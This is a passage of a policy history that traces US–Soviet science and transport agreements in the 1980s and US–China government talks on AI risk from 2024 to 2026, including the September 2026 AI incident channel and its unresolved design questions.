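Soviet negotiators had asked for new cooperation in science and technology in their 1984 draft of the exchanges agreement. In April 1986, Negroponte and Velikhov discussed fusion and science more generally. The two sides held exploratory talks in 1987 on replacing the 1972 agreement, but they wanted different things.

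Ed McSweegan, an American microbiologist who discussed the talks with Stec, said the United States wanted to work in fields such as chemistry, geology and the life sciences, where some Soviet researchers were among the world's best. It also wanted individual scientists to be able to propose projects, wherever they worked. Under the old agreement, working groups had to submit topics to a joint commission before laboratories could begin work.

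The Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology at first insisted on the 1972 agreement, which included applied research, while the Soviet Academy was more interested in the American proposal. They probably disagreed because a narrower agreement would shift some work and influence from the State Committee to the Academy.

Limiting the agreement to basic science also helped American officials answer concerns about technology transfer, because cooperation in mathematics or geology was easier to defend than access to industrial methods. But it meant that the Soviet Union would get help in fields where it was already strong, and little of the industrial know-how it lacked.

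In early 1988 American officials expected formal negotiations to begin within weeks and hoped to have an agreement for that summer's summit. They missed that date. George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Paris during a conference on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise to Investigate U.S. Stand on Libyan Plant, Shultz Says*. They signed it on 8 January 1989, six and a half years after the old agreement lapsed and less than two weeks before Shultz left office.

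Most of the delay came before formal negotiations began. The clearest reason is the disagreement over applied research, since the two governments had to decide what kind of cooperation they wanted before they could draft an agreement. They also had less need to hurry because the academies' 1986 agreement already provided for visits and workshops in basic research. The space negotiators, by contrast, had specific projects to work from, several of which depended on spacecraft with fixed launch dates.

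It is harder to tell how much disputes over intellectual property contributed to the delay of the 1989 science agreement. Joint research can produce inventions, so governments need rules on who owns the results and who may use them. By May 1990 American officials listed intellectual property provisions among the main features of a new ocean agreement. This shows that they cared about the issue by then, but not that it had delayed the earlier agreement.

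On 6 May 1989, officials signed two agreements for joint research. One, between the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Soviet Academy, covered eight disciplines, according to The Scientist's *Grass-Roots Approach To U.S.-Soviet Joint Science Will Sprout Slowly*. Scientists could now propose projects to the funding agencies in their own countries, but they had to find partners and money themselves.

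Many Soviet scientists were not used to working this way. Gershon Sher, who managed international programmes at the NSF, said they had reservations about how the system would work and benefit their research. The Americans had removed the joint commission because they saw it as an obstacle, but it had also brought people together and given them topics. Without it, the new agreement depended on scientists who already had contacts or were willing to look for them.

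### Oceans, transport and energy

The oceans agreement was still largely dormant when it was due to expire in December 1984, but the governments evidently extended it. They extended it again at the Washington summit on 9 December 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. If the previous extension was for three years, the agreement would otherwise have expired six days later.

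The two countries later made a broader ocean studies agreement. In a fact sheet of 31 May 1990, the White House (1990) described plans to share research ships, use each other's ports and publish joint results openly. In the agreement's preamble, which the Marine Mammal Commission reproduces, the negotiators referred to the agreements on exchanges, the environment and basic science. By then the two countries could build on several agreements that had either survived or replaced earlier ones.

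The transportation agreement took longer to replace. In December 1987, more than four years after the United States broke off talks on extending it, Reagan and Gorbachev were still urging their negotiators to conclude a new one. By then, the two governments had found other ways to handle the most urgent problems in civil aviation, the old agreement's last active field.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Japan signed an agreement on air safety in the North Pacific on 19 November 1985, after three rounds of talks that year. They agreed to set up emergency communication lines between air traffic control centres in Anchorage, Khabarovsk and Tokyo, and specified what each country should do to help an aircraft in trouble. At the Washington summit, the US and Soviet governments agreed on nonstop flights between New York and Moscow, which Pan American and Aeroflot would operate jointly from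 May 1988. A general transport agreement was probably less pressing because other agreements covered safety and airline routes.

When Reagan and Gorbachev reviewed a long list of agreements and negotiations in December 1987, they did not mention the lapsed energy agreement. But officials could work on some energy subjects without reviving it. Fusion exchanges and plans for a permanent working group on reactor safety came under the atomic energy agreement, and the academies had begun their own projects on saving energy in 1986.

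## US–China talks on AI risk, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and did not hold a second round until September 2026. By then, economic officials had taken over the talks from diplomats and security staff. The Chinese government called the September session the first. The two sides promised to meet again by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they did.

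### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

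The Americans said in advance that they wanted to discuss risks, not joint research, and that they would not negotiate over US technology policy, which included export controls meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The Chinese delegation objected to the controls anyway and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, but added that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments issued separate accounts and set no date for another round.

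The US and China discussed a second round of talks when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, but it did not take place. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election eleven days earlier.

Neither government announced that the dialogue had ended. The change of president in January 2025 helps explain the silence that followed, because the American officials who had run the talks left office, but it does not explain the silence of the previous eight months. Probably neither side had gained enough in Geneva to press hard for more. The Chinese had made no progress on chips, and the Americans had come to exchange views, so they had nothing left to settle.

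The US–China talks also had no agreement that could lapse. The two leaders had promised talks and their officials had held one round, but there was no text, standing committee or fixed interval between meetings, so the talks could end without anyone deciding to end them. American negotiators had wanted annual meetings in the 1985 US–Soviet exchanges agreement partly to make it harder for exchanges to end this way.

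### What carried on without the governments

Unofficial talks lasted much longer. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a track-two dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, seven years before the governments met again, and it was still running when they did. John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. In 2020 they argued publicly that the two countries should discuss limits on AI in weapons.

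Scientists held their own series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose conveners included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Venice in September 2024, participants urged governments to make emergency preparedness agreements that would include incident reporting. Two years later, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Officials could have taken the idea from the scientists or, just as easily, from military hotlines.

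The US–China science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, lapsed on 27 August 2024 after two six-month extensions. On 13 December, the two governments revived it for five years, backdated to the lapse. Washington limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, so it could not be the basis for joint work on advanced AI. American officials had similarly narrowed the 1989 science agreement with the Soviet Union.

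Contacts between AI safety institutes were even weaker. The United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, but China was not a member of the network. Chinese institutions formed their own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. Both countries therefore had specialists responsible for working with foreign counterparts, but no standing arrangement for them to work with each other.

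In 2024 the two governments backed each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. China supported an American text on safe AI in March, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July. Their positions then diverged. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Beijing still treats the UN as the proper place for global rules. In September 2026 a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

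It is hard to show that any of these contacts led to the restart. The track-two talks kept a group of specialists on both sides familiar with each other and the subject, which must have made the official talks easier to prepare. But the Chinese government credits the restart to the two leaders and their trade teams. Brookings played a clearer role afterward. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion there in October, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced another for 23 November, on how the two governments were advancing the dialogue and the incident channel.

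The most important surviving channel was the economic talks. American and Chinese economic officials had met regularly since 2025 to discuss tariffs, minerals and farm goods. By September 2026 they had held eight rounds, more than had been held through any AI channel between the two governments, and these officials restarted the AI talks.

### A restart through trade talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they also agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety.

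Specialists disagreed about how much this was worth. An assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) found the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an expert forum from DigiChina at Stanford University, was less certain about what the newly announced channels would deliver.

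Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious and thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They also expected tighter American controls whatever happened in the talks.

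The trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer began talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. Their most urgent business was a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. By the second day, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was reporting that the teams had discussed AI.

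China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in its statement on the results that Bessent and He would lead an AI dialogue within the trade consultations. They had already held the first session, on the risks and benefits of AI, and would hold the next by the end of November. They had also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The ministry listed AI seventh of ten items, after coal, farm goods and financial services and before airline flights.

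The ministry's count leaves out the 2024 Geneva talks. A spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) more narrowly called the new session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which is accurate. The governments made little use of the 2024 talks. They gave the subject to different ministries and more senior people, and did not present the session as the second round officials had once discussed.

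Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House both announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, in the American account, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials continued to call it artificial intelligence.

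The restart took about four months from the Beijing summit to the first session. It was quick because officials needed no new legal text and could add AI to the agenda of a meeting already scheduled, but it produced only a short list of commitments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The leaders also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

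### The channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, and Bessent focused on it in the pre-summit talks. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". If an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, the channel is meant to let the government of the country it came from warn the other government quickly. The other government can then protect itself and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

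The governments left most practical questions open. The table draws on the Commerce Ministry's statement, Berkowitz's report and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | Public answer by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who leads the dialogue? | Bessent and He Lifeng |
| What should each side report? | Serious incidents involving its own models |
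| How serious must an incident be? | None |
| What must a warning contain? | None |
| Who staffs the channel? | None |
| What happens after a warning? | None |

The threshold is the hardest of these. If criminals used a freely available Chinese model to break into an American hospital, Washington might call that an incident involving a Chinese model, while Beijing might call it an ordinary crime. Bessent has publicly said that "dangerous" Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks, so such a case is plausible. If the threshold is so low that the channel fills up with such complaints, officials will stop treating its messages as urgent, but if it is too high, they may never use the channel, and nobody will know whether it works.

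A government may also be reluctant to report its own side's failures, because it would have to admit that something has gone wrong at a leading company and might show a rival what that company's systems can do. Officials will be most tempted to keep quiet about a capability that nobody abroad knows about yet, even though a warning would be most useful then.

Earlier US–China hotlines give some grounds for doubt, since a hotline is useful only if officials are allowed to answer it. Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 on a hotline for cyber incidents, with ministerial talks twice a year. Officials held three rounds of these talks by the end of 2016 and one more under a new name in October 2017, and then stopped. In February 2023, on the day American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary.

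Gilad Abiri (2026) makes a different criticism in *What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. He welcomes the channel as a good first step but points out that officials can use it only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become official US policy stands in the way.

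### November 2026

Bessent seemed to move in Abiri's direction in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This falls well short of common rules, because two governments can compare tests without requiring any company to pass them. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent also said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

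In the days before that meeting, the United States took two steps that China disliked. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The United States had also signed a pact with nine countries on AI supply chains. China News Service (2026) reported that Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry, asked about the pact on 16 November, objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI but confirmed that the two governments were in touch about the leaders' meeting.

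Trump and Xi met on 19 November as planned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a friendly meeting that left the arguments over chips and export controls unresolved. The new restrictions did not stop the leaders from discussing AI risk three days later. In 2024 the chip dispute had taken up part of the only AI meeting the two governments held.

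The two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same answer, he described a narrower promise covering only "major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. If there was a joint commitment on military AI, it would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but the two governments would first have to agree on what it covers.

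Neither account mentions a new session of the Bessent–He dialogue. On 24 November, six days before the deadline, Abiri's article still described the next round as set for that month. The governments may have met in the last week of November, decided to count their officials' discussions in Shenzhen as the next round, or missed the deadline. A short delay would do little harm by itself, but this was the new channel's first deadline, and the Geneva talks ended because nobody arranged a second meeting.

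Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI risk in mid-December, when they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have much else to discuss, because the trade truce, which negotiators extended in September, expires on 10 January 2027. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to test how far relations could improve.

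### Making the channel last

The simplest proposal is for each government to name an office to send and receive warnings, with a deputy and a phone line staffed at all hours. Bessent and He have the authority to settle disputes, but a treasury secretary and a vice premier are poorly suited to checking whether unfamiliar software has escaped from a laboratory. Permanent staff are also more likely to stay through a change of government. The Geneva dialogue depended on political appointees in Washington, who all left at the same time.

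Regular meetings would make the talks less likely to end quietly, as the Geneva talks did. The September agreement set only one date and no interval for later meetings, so the two sides have to arrange each round separately. However, a fixed schedule would not guarantee that the talks continue. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight sets of talks with Washington, including regular military meetings and talks on climate change. Fifteen months later, at Woodside, the leaders agreed to resume the military contacts.

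That episode is the best argument for keeping AI safety separate from other disputes, but the current design ties them together. The officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate over tariffs, and Bessent speaks for the administration on chip controls. If the truce collapses in January, He and Bessent may stop meeting, and the AI talks would then stop too, even if neither side had a complaint about AI. Beijing could easily explain a suspension in terms that Chinese statements already use. Guo described the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Beijing could decide that a new round of chip restrictions fails that test.

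But a separate dialogue, though it might be safer from a quarrel over tariffs, could still lapse from neglect. The Geneva dialogue was separate from the trade talks, and it met once. AI came back when officials attached it to negotiations that both leaders cared about and that were going to happen anyway. Dividing the work would probably be better. The ministers could keep AI on their agenda, where they can give it attention and settle disputes, while specialists run the incident channel under a short separate agreement that includes a written promise to keep it open when other talks stop. Either government could still break the promise, but it would have to do so openly.

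Some critics oppose the talks altogether because they think the talks could give the other side an advantage. Supporters in the United States have made this objection harder to answer by arguing that the talks are useful for learning about China. Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and they will wonder what their own delegation is revealing.

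The danger depends on what the two sides exchange. Sharing a telephone number, a reporting form or a general method for testing whether people can shut down a model gives a rival little help. Test results for a particular model are more sensitive, and a description of how someone got round its safeguards could help an attacker. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are also sensitive, because a good set of questions can show an attacker what they need to know. These risks are reasons to limit the content of the talks, but much weaker reasons to refuse a line for emergency warnings.

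Another worry is that one side will demand concessions in return for talks on safety. Beijing might offer to keep talking in return for chips, or Washington might offer talks to get minerals. Putting AI on a list with coal and tariffs invites such bargaining. A government can protect itself by asking for little in advance and by refusing to make concessions in return for meetings. It also helps if both sides need the channel, since closing it would then hurt the side that threatened to do so. Both sides could plausibly need a channel for warnings about a dangerous model spreading across borders, but they are less likely to need one for a general exchange of views about risks and benefits.

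So far, the most persuasive objection is that talks may replace action. Leaders can get credit for announcing a dialogue without regulating any company. Trump agreed to the incident channel at the same summit at which he said he was reluctant to add guardrails. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but thought competition loomed over it. Still, neither government would necessarily have passed stricter rules if the talks had failed. American opponents of regulation often argue that China would not hold back, and a working dialogue is one of the few ways to check this. Abiri's agenda would test the claim because officials would have to explain what they already require of developers at home.

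### How AI differs from space science

In the 1980s NASA and the Soviet Academy could promise to exchange data because they, or laboratories they worked with, had it. In the US and China, companies rather than governments build the leading AI models, and their engineers are usually the first to know when one misbehaves. A government can pass on a warning only if a company has told it enough in time. A 2025 California law required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days. That is too slow for a hotline, and the reports go to Sacramento instead of the Treasury in Washington. China has the same problem, although its government has more power to demand information from companies.

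This also makes it less clear who should attend the talks. Company scientists understand the systems best, but their firms compete with each other and have trade secrets to protect. Without them, officials may spend their meetings on general statements because they don't know enough to be more specific. As a compromise, the governments could send technical staff from public testing bodies, as long as those bodies have seen the companies' most capable models and not just the ones on sale.

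The pace of change is a second difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its leading model, the day before the Geneva meeting. During the 28 months without talks, companies in both countries released models that work through problems step by step before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it was much closer to the American leaders than many people had assumed. A list of risks drawn up in Geneva would have needed rewriting by the time the talks resumed. Space negotiators could attach a fixed list of projects to an agreement and expect it to make sense for five years, but for AI it would be wiser to agree on a procedure for updating the list and let specialists use it every few months.

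Long gaps between meetings also set back AI talks more than they did US–Soviet work in space medicine. After the freeze of the early 1980s, American and Soviet specialists could resume with similar instruments and the same series of flights. AI specialists who return after two years have to learn again what the other side is building, who is in charge of it and what its tests measure.

Military use is the hardest difference between AI and space cooperation to design around. Space negotiators avoided much of the trouble over technology by choosing work such as comparing maps of Venus. There is no comparable list of harmless AI models, because the same general-purpose model can help a student write a program, find a weakness in a bank's software and sort through intelligence reports. Washington restricts chip sales to China for the same reason. After Shenzhen, Bessent confirmed that the most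 advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which he called second-tier. He described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Promises about military AI are also difficult to check from outside. Seismometers could detect secret nuclear tests, but no instrument can reveal to the United States or China whether the other's officers really considered a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. The promise Bessent described would therefore depend on what each side was willing to show the other about how its forces make decisions.
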